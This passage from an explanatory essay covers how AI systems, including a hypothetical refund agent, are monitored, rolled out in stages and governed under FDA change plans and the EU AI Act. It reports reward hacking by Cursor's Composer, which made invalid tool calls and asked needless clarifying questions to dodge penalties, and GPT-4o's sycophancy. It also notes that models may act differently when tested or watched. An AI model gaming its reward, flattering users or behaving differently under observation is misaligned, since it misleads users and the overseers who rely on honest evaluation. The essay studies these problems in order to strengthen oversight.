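| New | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| New | None of these | Approve |
| In use | Sensitivity below 0.65 on the newest batch, or 0.02 to 0.03 below its result on the fixed set, or drift score above 0.90 | Alarm, alongside any decision above |

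The hard floor of 0.65 is roughly what hospitals already get from standard early-warning scores, so AEGIS rejects any model that would do worse than existing practice. A shop could set its own floor at the error rate of its human clerks. The comparison with the first approved version is meant to catch a slow decline that a comparison with last month's version would miss.

In rounds 0 to 5, the data came from one hospital, the drift score stayed at zero, and AEGIS approved every version. The later rounds tested the other rules.

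- **Round 6.** Half the new patients came from a second hospital. The drift score reached 0.412 and AEGIS gave conditional approval.
- **Round 7.** The new batch was clean, but the second hospital's records were now part of the training data and sensitivity fell to 0.702. That is well above the floor but 0.021 below the first approved version, so AEGIS sent the model to clinical review.
- **Round 8.** The researchers distorted all 34 inputs for a batch of 100 patients. The drift score hit 1.000 and the alarm sounded for the version in use. The batch was too small to damage the new version, which AEGIS approved.
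- **Round 10.** The researchers corrupted the labels and inputs of 25,000 records. The new version's sensitivity collapsed to 0.428, so AEGIS rejected it and also raised the alarm. The hospital then had a failing model in use and no acceptable replacement.

A system with just the hard floor would have acted only in round 10. That is good evidence for having several kinds of threshold, but round 8 shows a weakness. The version approved in that round had a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than the 0.702 that triggered clinical review in round 7. The full system approved it because, with the alarm in place, it defers the comparison with the first version. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a failing model in the field makes its replacement more urgent, but that seems a reason to hurry the review rather than skip it. The drift bands also have a gap. A score of 0.5 leads to conditional approval, but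 under the published rules a score of 0.8 leads to full approval with no drift alarm, provided the other checks pass. The researchers left the gap deliberately, to stop decisions from flipping near a boundary.

Rounds 6 to 10 were designed to produce particular decisions, so they show that the rules work as written. A separate test, closer to ordinary use, drew 100 batches of real patients from each hospital at each batch size and checked whether the drift score could distinguish the second hospital from the first.

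| Patients in batch | How well the score ranks the two hospitals (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches that crossed 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital crossed the threshold at any size. With 100 patients the score already separated the hospitals perfectly, but the trigger never fired. The score rises with batch size because a larger batch makes more of the 34 shifts statistically significant, even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same. A threshold of 0.30 is therefore harder to reach with 100 patients than with 1,000, so whoever sets the threshold also has to set the batch size.

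AEGIS's drift score detects only shifts in inputs. A change like the shop's new return period would show up only in the check on the version in use, once experts had labelled the new cases. Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative, and they didn't measure how much work the reviews would create. In a second test, on brain scans with real differences between groups of patients, AEGIS rejected the last five versions of a tumour-mapping model after its accuracy score fell from 0.742 to between 0.698 and 0.723. That test used only approval, rejection and the alarm.

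The same design works for an agent with a memory. The shop could freeze the refund agent's memory every Friday and test the agent on 4,000 old claims with known answers before putting the new memory into use on Monday. At the approved error rate, the shop would expect 40 errors, give or take about six. Sixty errors, a rate of 1.5%, would be three standard deviations above that and a sensible threshold for review. The daily audits would provide the separate alarm. When the refund policy changes, someone also has to update the known answers, or the test will count decisions that follow the old policy as correct.

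### Choosing what to measure

Even a carefully set threshold is useless on the wrong metric. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have little or no power to detect a change that its chosen measure doesn't reflect. For example, the shorter return period left the number and size of refunds unchanged, so a monitor that tracked only those would have missed it. The shop can choose from at least six kinds of measurement.

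| Measurement | Example in the refund agent | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Share of refunds paid without checking with the courier | At once, for every claim | Wrong decisions reached by the usual steps |
| Tool errors | Failed order lookups and repeated attempts | At once | False data that looks normal |
| Cost | Dollars refunded and computing cost per claim | At once | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
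| Stated reasoning | Share of explanations that mention a customer's loyalty | At once | Reasons the agent doesn't state |
| Reviewers' corrections | Rejections among the 100 refunds above $200 | Within hours | Problems confined to smaller refunds |
| Audited outcomes | Wrong refunds among 200 random cases | After the audit | Small rises and rare errors |

The first four measurements cover every claim immediately, but a change in them may be harmless or even an improvement. Audits measure what the shop cares about, but slowly, so it makes sense to use the fast measurements to direct them. If payments without a receipt rise from 2% of refunds to 6%, the shop can audit 100 of them that afternoon instead of waiting for random sampling to find them.

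An agent's stated reasoning can show a change that doesn't appear in its results. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons, which someone might later exploit. They concede that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat a shift in that reasoning only as grounds for a review.

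For agents that learn, measuring what each memory does also helps. *DriftGuard* (2026) records whether a memory changes the agent's next action, including the tool it picks, the details it enters, or the order and purpose of its calls. The receipt note, for instance, changes the refund agent's next call from "ask for a receipt" to "pay". *DriftGuard* scores the effects on security and task completion separately, since a changed plan may do no harm.

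### Cumulative sums on agents' traces

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied cumulative sums to traces, the step-by-step records of what agents do. The monitor records each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, the tool called, the time taken and any error. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and the worse its prediction, the more the monitor adds to a running score. Text, uncertainty and actions have separate scores, and the alarm goes off when any score exceeds a threshold set from healthy runs.

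Dubey collected 2,823 runs, most of them on small open models and some on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are well behind today's best. Many of the failures were inserted deliberately. The monitor caught 48% to 100% of the times the agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the set of runs. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five sets that included them. It did much worse when the agent behaved normally on bad information, catching at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document.

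Simple fixed checks did better than the monitor. On one set of runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). A check that recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60% and flagged no healthy runs. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every call the task required, raised the catch rate to 96%. Dubey wrote these checks after looking at failures in that set, so 120 later runs provide a fairer test. On those runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and again flagged no healthy runs. The refund agent's software could similarly confirm that the agent looked up the order before paying and that the refund doesn't exceed the purchase price. Such checks need no baseline or alarm line, so a shop should add them before it builds any statistical monitor.

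The monitor also depended heavily on the agent's underlying model. When Dubey fitted it to runs from one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again once refitted to the new model's runs. A vendor's model update can therefore make the monitor unreliable just when the shop most needs it. Narayanan and Nagaraj would include a new baseline in the retest after such an update.

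Every monitor that compared each step with a prediction missed slow changes of goal, because each step still followed naturally from the one before. These monitors also cover single runs rather than weeks of work. One of them might catch the refund agent repeating the same lookup, but if the agent gradually becomes more generous with refunds over a month, the change will show up only in audited outcomes.

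Some alarms don't need a person. When a fixed check failed, Dubey's software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed and let it continue. This corrected 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without being told anything. The refund agent would have to make its second attempt before the payment goes out, and the shop could reserve human review for claims where that attempt also fails.

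## The case for widening an agent's freedom in stages

A monitor compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, but a new agent has none. Supporters of staged rollout would give a new agent little freedom at first and more as its record grows. In a staged rollout, a company releases a system to growing shares of its users or tasks, with a test to pass before each step. If the system fails, the company rolls it back to the earlier version. An untested agent can then do only limited damage, and the company can base each step on live results instead of a forecast.

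The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports this view in its companion report on agents, which states that organisations can relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable, rather than granting it autonomy by default. The report says developers should base these decisions on performance data, and the organisations that use agents should set the conditions for expanding or restricting autonomy. It also describes an AWS approach in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security incident.

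The shop can widen its refund agent's freedom in two ways. It can give the agent more claims, starting with 1% of them, or it can allow more kinds of action, such as larger refunds or changes to bank accounts. If software picks the first 1% of claims at random, they will resemble the other 99%, so the agent's early record is a fair guide to how it will handle the rest. A good record on $50 refunds is much weaker evidence of how it will handle $900 ones.

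### A plan for each stage

Suppose the shop wants to move the refund agent to a new model. The shop worries most about misdirected payments, where the agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger's account. Customers who don't receive their money complain, usually within a week, so the shop learns of these errors without an audit. A plan might look like this.

| Share of claims | Length | Test for promotion | Condition for rollback | Who can promote |
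|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days (200 claims) | No misdirected payments | Any misdirected payment | Duty manager |
| 10% | 15 days (3,000 claims) | No misdirected payments, and no clear rise in wrong refunds | Any misdirected payment, or a clear rise in wrong refunds | Head of customer service |
| 100% | 15 days (30,000 claims) | The same | The same | Finance director, who gives final approval |

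Each stage should also stay open for another week after its last claim, so that late complaints can arrive. Software can roll the agent back automatically, but a person should decide whether to promote it, because a mistaken promotion exposes ten times as many customers to the agent's errors, while an unnecessary rollback only takes up some of the shop's time.

A rollback has to cover the agent's memory as well as its model. If both versions share one memory, notes saved by the new version will keep influencing the old one after the rollback. The shop therefore needs a separate memory for each version during the rollout. The Singapore Consensus mentions a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that staff can undo them together. Staff could undo store credit this way if customers haven't spent it.

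The shop's records also need to distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that a log of failures without their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use it cautiously. For the refund agent, a log that just counts "errors" would mix refunds wrongly refused with refunds sent to strangers.

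### How many clean cases are enough

A clean record doesn't show that the rate of harm is zero. If each claim independently has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n claims is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

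The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because no patient has been harmed yet.

To show with 95% confidence that the agent misdirects fewer than 1 payment in 10,000, the shop needs 30,000 claims without a misdirected payment. That takes 15 days at full traffic, 150 days at 10% and 1,500 days, or just over four years, at 1%. The 1% stage limits harm best but produces the least evidence. After its ten days, it can rule out only misdirection rates above 1.5%. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 5,000 would pass it 96% of the time.

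The first stage is still worth having, because complaints arrive late. If the new version misdirects 1 payment in 100 and the first complaint takes a week, the shop will have misdirected about 140 payments at full traffic, but only one or two at 1% of traffic. A small stage protects well against frequent failures but does little against rare ones, because the shop needs 30,000 claims to detect those, however slowly it collects them.

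The test can also reject good agents. An agent that misdirects only 1 payment in 100,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 claims, and under this plan the shop would roll it back if that happened.

For harms that only an audit can reveal, moving from 10% to full traffic exposes ten times as many customers without producing any more evidence. The shop audits 200 refunds a day, so checking 30,000 takes 150 days at full traffic. It takes just as long at 10%, where the new version handles 200 claims a day and staff can audit every one.

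### Choosing the size of the next step

Developers of self-driving cars face a much harder version of this problem. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average American driver, they would need about 275 million miles without a death. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that only large-scale use can settle how safe the cars are, but not knowing how safe they are is a reason not to allow it.

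Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, get around this by asking a narrower question: how much longer can a system with a clean record run with, say, a 95% chance of no accident? The answer depends on the length of the record and on how confident the operator was beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues assume the worst about everything else. Suppose the new refund agent has handled 3,000 claims without misdirecting a payment. The question is then how many more it can handle with a 95% chance of misdirecting none.

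| Confidence beforehand that the agent has no such fault | Further claims with a 95% chance of no misdirected payment |
|---|---|
| 93% | 30,000 |
| 92% | 15,000 |
| 82% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 7% | 120 |

The shop's plan goes from 3,000 claims at the 10% stage to 30,000 at full traffic. For a step that large, the shop must already be 93% confident before the agent handles any live claims, so most of the assurance comes from design and earlier testing. A fixed check in the payment software, confirming that the receiving account belongs to the customer, might justify that much confidence because it is simple enough to test thoroughly. If the shop is only 82% confident at the start, it should only double the total number of claims at each step. It would then take about three and a half steps, instead of one, to go from 3,000 claims to a total of 33,000.

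The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident removes all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think it suits machines doing limited tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, it works only in the early period and between upgrades. A refund agent that saves new memories every day is more like the cars, and people disagree about whether its record still counts after it has learned.

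### Checking results before the stage is over

The 10% stage also has to show that the new version makes no more ordinary mistakes than the old one. Engineers check this with a canary test, in which software randomly assigns some claims to the new version and a comparable control group to the old one. If a storm brings in unusual claims, both groups receive them, so the shop won't blame the new version for the extra errors. However, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions make equally often, such as applying an outdated return period.

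An ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if staff run it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix ran such tests repeatedly as results came in, because they wanted to stop bad releases early. Each extra test adds another opportunity for a false alarm. With a 5% limit on false alarms for each test, testing a growing sample ten times at even intervals raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

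Checking the results more than once can also let a bad version pass. Suppose the shop finds one misdirected payment in 30,000 claims and continues instead of rolling back. One failure in about 47,400 claims would also meet the 95% standard if the shop had planned that test from the start. But an agent that misdirects exactly 1 payment in 10,000 now has two chances to pass. It has a 5% chance of no failures at 30,000 claims and a further 2.6% chance of just one failure by 47,400, so it passes 7.6% of the time.

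Sequential tests keep their stated error rate however often staff check the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops them for counts of events such as software errors. The shop could use a simple test of this kind. Every day, staff audit 100 refunds from each version. If the two versions are equally good, each wrong refund is equally likely to come from either. Staff keep a score that starts at 1, and multiply it by 4/3 for each wrong refund from the new version and by 2/3 for each one from the old version.

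If the versions are equally good, the two multipliers average out to 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check the score after every audited refund and roll back as soon as it reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of rejecting an equally good version.

If the new version's error rate is 10% instead of 1%, the score reaches 20 in a little over a day. If the rate has only doubled to 2%, the test needs about 53 wrong refunds, which takes 18 days, longer than the 15-day stage. The shop should either extend the stage or audit more. Doubling the audits would cut the time to nine days.

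Lindon and colleagues apply the same principle to whole distributions, because a new release can leave the average wait for a video unchanged while lengthening the longest waits. Their test puts a margin of error around the difference between the versions. It rejects the release as soon as the margin excludes zero, and accepts it once the whole margin lies within a tolerance the developers chose. Without the second rule, a good release could stay in testing indefinitely.

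In one Netflix trial, the method took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. In another, it took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. But the sequential test has a wider margin, 8.7 percentage points at 95% with 1,000 observations of one version, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary test. It therefore needs about four times as much data to reach the same precision. Netflix has plenty of data, but the shop finds only a few wrong refunds a day.

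### An update that passed its trial

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update got through review because tests on stored datasets, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

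Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement of it to weigh against the good results. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The first users to receive the update may have had it for about five days.

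OpenAI first released the update to only a small share of users, but its trial measured the wrong thing. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same ratings, so a model trained to win approval would do well. A longer trial with the same measures would probably have made the launch look even safer. The refund agent could pass in the same way if the shop gave it more freedom based on customer satisfaction, since customers are usually happy to receive refunds they aren't owed.

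The testers noticed something, but no rule specified what OpenAI had to do about it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when those concerns rest on impressions and the trial results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. A shop could give its auditors similar power with a rule that any written concern from them stops the agent's promotion until the head of customer service has answered it.

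### When a new version arrives every few hours

OpenAI could return to an earlier version because it released updates only occasionally. Some products change much faster. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company retrains Tab on the suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

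Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs tests to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse. In a live comparison, the changes to Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

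A stage can be very short if there is enough traffic and failures show up immediately. One per cent of Tab's traffic over two hours is about 330,000 requests. If the requests were independent and none crashed the editor, Cursor could rule out a crash rate above about 1 in 110,000. The refund agent would be much harder to test this quickly. It handles about 417 claims in five hours at full traffic, and a clean record on those would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 140.

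More traffic doesn't help catch harms that take time to appear. If a flaw in Composer's code is discovered a week later, Cursor could have released 33 newer versions by then. But releasing a version to users is part of how Cursor trains it, so holding each one back for a week would slow improvement. It would also interfere with the training, which works best when the data come from the same version that Cursor is about to update.

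Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

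If every version made 1% fewer edits than the last, edits would fall 28% after 33 versions, so Cursor would need to compare each version with a fixed earlier one, as AEGIS does. At Cursor's pace, people don't have long to examine each version, so their approval has to cover the retraining process and its tests.

### When early stages are easier than later ones

Critics object that an agent can earn more freedom by doing easy work well and then fail on hard work. If the shop starts the refund agent on simple claims, its record will look good, but its error rate on damaged goods is eleven times as high. Summer Yue's email agent passed its small trial and then failed on her full inbox.

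Random selection solves this when the shop only increases the number of claims and the mix of claims stays the same. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using a car's summer record to predict its safety in winter. For a new kind of action, supporters can reply that the agent should propose the action for a while before it may act alone. The refund agent already does this with refunds above $200.

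Suppose the shop wants to raise that approval limit from $200 to $500. A review costs $2, so paying a $500 refund without one is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is below 2/500, or 0.4%. To show this by the rule of three, the shop needs 750 proposals in a row without a mistake. If 50 refunds a day fall between $200 and $500, that takes 15 days. At its approved error rate of 1%, the agent would make seven or eight mistakes in that time, and the limit would stay at $200. This works only if reviewers judge every proposal carefully, and people often check less as they come to trust an agent.

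Critics also point out that an agent may behave differently when it is watched. The Singapore Consensus warns that a model may recognise a test and understate its harmful capabilities. Live stages reduce this problem because the claims and customers are real, and the shop can avoid telling the agent which stage it is in. But an agent with a memory may still learn that people review refunds above $200, and it may handle those more carefully than it would without review.

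The shop could test for this by letting five randomly chosen refunds between $200 and $500 go through each day without approval and auditing them afterwards. If these refunds average $350 and 1% are wrong, the errors would cost about $17.50 a day. Collecting a sample of 750 refunds would take 150 days.

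## The case for approving future changes in advance

The refund agent would keep saving new memories while the shop collected its random sample of refunds, so the shop would be testing a series of slightly different agents. Supporters of change plans assume that such a system will change, so they want the approver to decide at the start which later changes the owner may make and what test each one must pass. The owner makes those changes without asking again, and returns to the approver only for changes that fall outside the plan or fail their tests.

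The alternatives are to approve every version separately or to forbid changes. No outside body could examine a new version of Cursor's Composer every five hours. Forbidding changes does harm because a frozen model becomes less accurate as the world changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Europe, the cost of having updates reassessed often leads manufacturers of medical AI to sell models that stay the same after release.

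### What a change plan contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used to approve only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their original application. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts.

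The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal summary, explains that these changes, such as better performance for a particular group of patients, must be specific, limited and verifiable. The manufacturer also states how often updates may occur, whether they happen automatically, and whether every site gets the same update. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

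The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the protocol includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later change isn't in the plan, or can't meet its criteria, the manufacturer has to make a new submission. A plan also doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

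The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The plan would describe the kind of memory the agent may save, because the shop can't describe each memory beforehand. The shop would then test the memories in weekly batches.

| Change to the refund agent | In the plan? | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A week's new memories about refund claims | Yes | The agent passes a test on 4,000 old claims |
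| A new routine that uses only existing tools | Yes | The same test, plus a check that large refunds still wait for a person |
| A corrected instruction after a policy change | Yes | Staff update the known answers, then run the same test |
| A new model from the vendor | No | The finance director approves the agent again |
| A new tool, such as store credit | No | The same |
| A higher limit for refunds without review | No | The same |

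For its impact assessment, the shop would ask what each kind of change could damage. New memories might lead the agent to treat an exception as a rule, as happened with the customer who had lost a receipt. The 4,000 test claims should therefore include many without receipts.

### An update to software that reads lung scans

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, before resorting to a biopsy. The FDA authorized version 1 in 2024 and approved a change plan with it. The developers describe their update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026).

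Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the developers added a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the results of both models. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The developers trained version 2 on one group of patients and tested it on another. The test group was the 300 patients from version 1's main study, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet version 1's minimum standards, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also could not score more than ten percentage points below version 1 on either measure.

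| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) | Largest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | 10 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | 10 |

Version 2 passed because even the worst value in each interval is far from a ten-point loss. The evidence that it is better than version 1 is weaker. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

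A ten-point margin is wide for software that finds 41% of cases. With enough patients to measure the difference precisely, a version that found only 32% could have passed, although the 30% minimum would have prevented a second loss of that size. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so reusing them makes the comparison between versions fair but provides little evidence about patients today. If the developers use the same 300 patients for every future version, they may gradually favour changes that happen to suit those patients.

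Version 2 has only one earlier version to compare it with, the original. A third version could be compared with either version 2 or the original, and the choice matters a great deal if each update may be slightly worse than the last.

### Why few manufacturers have a plan

Few AI-enabled devices have a change plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports what the researchers could learn about those plans.

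| Part of the plan | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Protocol for making and testing them | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Details missing from a manufacturer's public documents may still be in the plan it gave the FDA. But when the protocol isn't public, a hospital can't tell what test an update has passed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance each change must reach.

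Hospitals may also fail to notice an update. Among the plans that explained how users would be notified, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a message in the software, and 30% direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. A doctor who read the instructions a year ago probably won't read them again without a prompt.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Uptake is probably low partly because the FDA's guidance was still a draft until December 2024. Freyer and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. They add that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The uptake figures don't show whether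 devices with plans are safer or improve faster.

### Substantial modification in European law

The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

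Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The company that makes the modification takes on the provider's duties, even if it bought the system from someone else. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that under the EU's general product guidance, a company need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

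The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand and had them assessed at the start. CERRE adds that the learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider can therefore get much the same freedom that an FDA change plan allows by describing future learning in its first assessment.

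Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, companies have to plan without examples of how authorities will apply the rule.

CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion and adds a tool that analyses video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

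- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for different demographic groups.
- It lowers the score that applicants need for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly affects its accuracy.

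Whether the first assessment covered a change matters more than how much technical work the change takes. Lowering the shortlist score alters no code, but it could change who gets an interview. CERRE therefore describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A provider that wrote only "periodic retraining" would leave itself a lot of freedom and give an authority little to check. If it wrote "monthly retraining on applications for the same jobs, with no group's selection rate moving by more than two points", an authority could check each update against a number.

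The rule also creates a problem for staged rollouts. CERRE says that when a company tests a new version on some users of a product already on sale, an authority could treat the trial as research or as deployment of a modified system. If the system is high-risk and the change is substantial, a trial treated as deployment could require a new assessment before it begins. The Act does allow high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, with a written plan, registration and the informed consent of participants.

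### Agents that nobody assessed for the task

All of these tests compare a changed system with an assessed one. Many agents run on general-purpose systems, which generally have no initial conformity assessment for a particular purpose. Without one, there is no list of foreseen changes and no assessed purpose that the agent could depart from.

The law is reasonably clear when a company deliberately gives such a system a high-risk task. If it builds a tool on a general chatbot to filter job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. CERRE finds the law less clear when a company licenses the same chatbot for all its staff and the hiring team gradually starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, without anyone deciding to deploy a hiring tool.

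An agent could even make that change without the staff's involvement. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to arrange interviews for a vacancy by Friday. There are 80 applicants and ten interview slots, so the agent ranks the applicants and invites the top ten. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but neither the vendor nor the manager chose it. CERRE concludes that the present rule suits agents like this poorly because their own behaviour determines their effective purpose, and it asks for guidance on who is responsible.

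Companies can also lose track of an assessed system when it depends on someone else's model. Khan and Saeed (2026) warn in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the original provider may retrain that model, changing how a medical system behaves without any action by the hospital. A change plan has to require the vendor to announce such updates, or the hospital may not know to run the test.

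Change plans may soon spread further in Europe, where the European Commission proposed adding them to its medical device law in December 2025. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but argue that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, so they don't suit systems that adapt in open-ended ways. They also say the proposal doesn't address agents. An agent's owner can narrow this gap by limiting what the agent may learn, as the shop does when it allows new memories but not new tools. But the agent then can't adapt in ways the owner didn't anticipate.

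CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the substantial modification rule, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series in which its paper appeared, would benefit from that reading. But CERRE also suggests a safeguard that would add to companies' work: authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates, none of them substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification.

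### How small permitted losses add up

That safeguard addresses the main objection to approving changes in advance, which is that every update can pass its test while the system gets steadily worse. Most tests allow a small loss, because random variation would otherwise block many harmless changes. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before, these losses can accumulate. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when they test each new drug against the latest approved one and accept it if it isn't much worse.

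Suppose the refund agent's plan allows a new batch of memories if the agent makes at most 12 more errors than the comparison version on the 4,000 test claims, a margin of 0.3 percentage points. The original version gets 40 claims wrong, or 1%, and each week's memories add eight errors. For simplicity, assume that the test measures every version exactly.

| Version | Wrong out of 4,000 | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
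|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | | |
| Update 1 | 48 | 8 more: approve | 8 more: approve |
| Update 2 | 56 | 8 more: approve | 16 more: reject |
| Update 5 | 80 | 8 more: approve | 40 more: reject |
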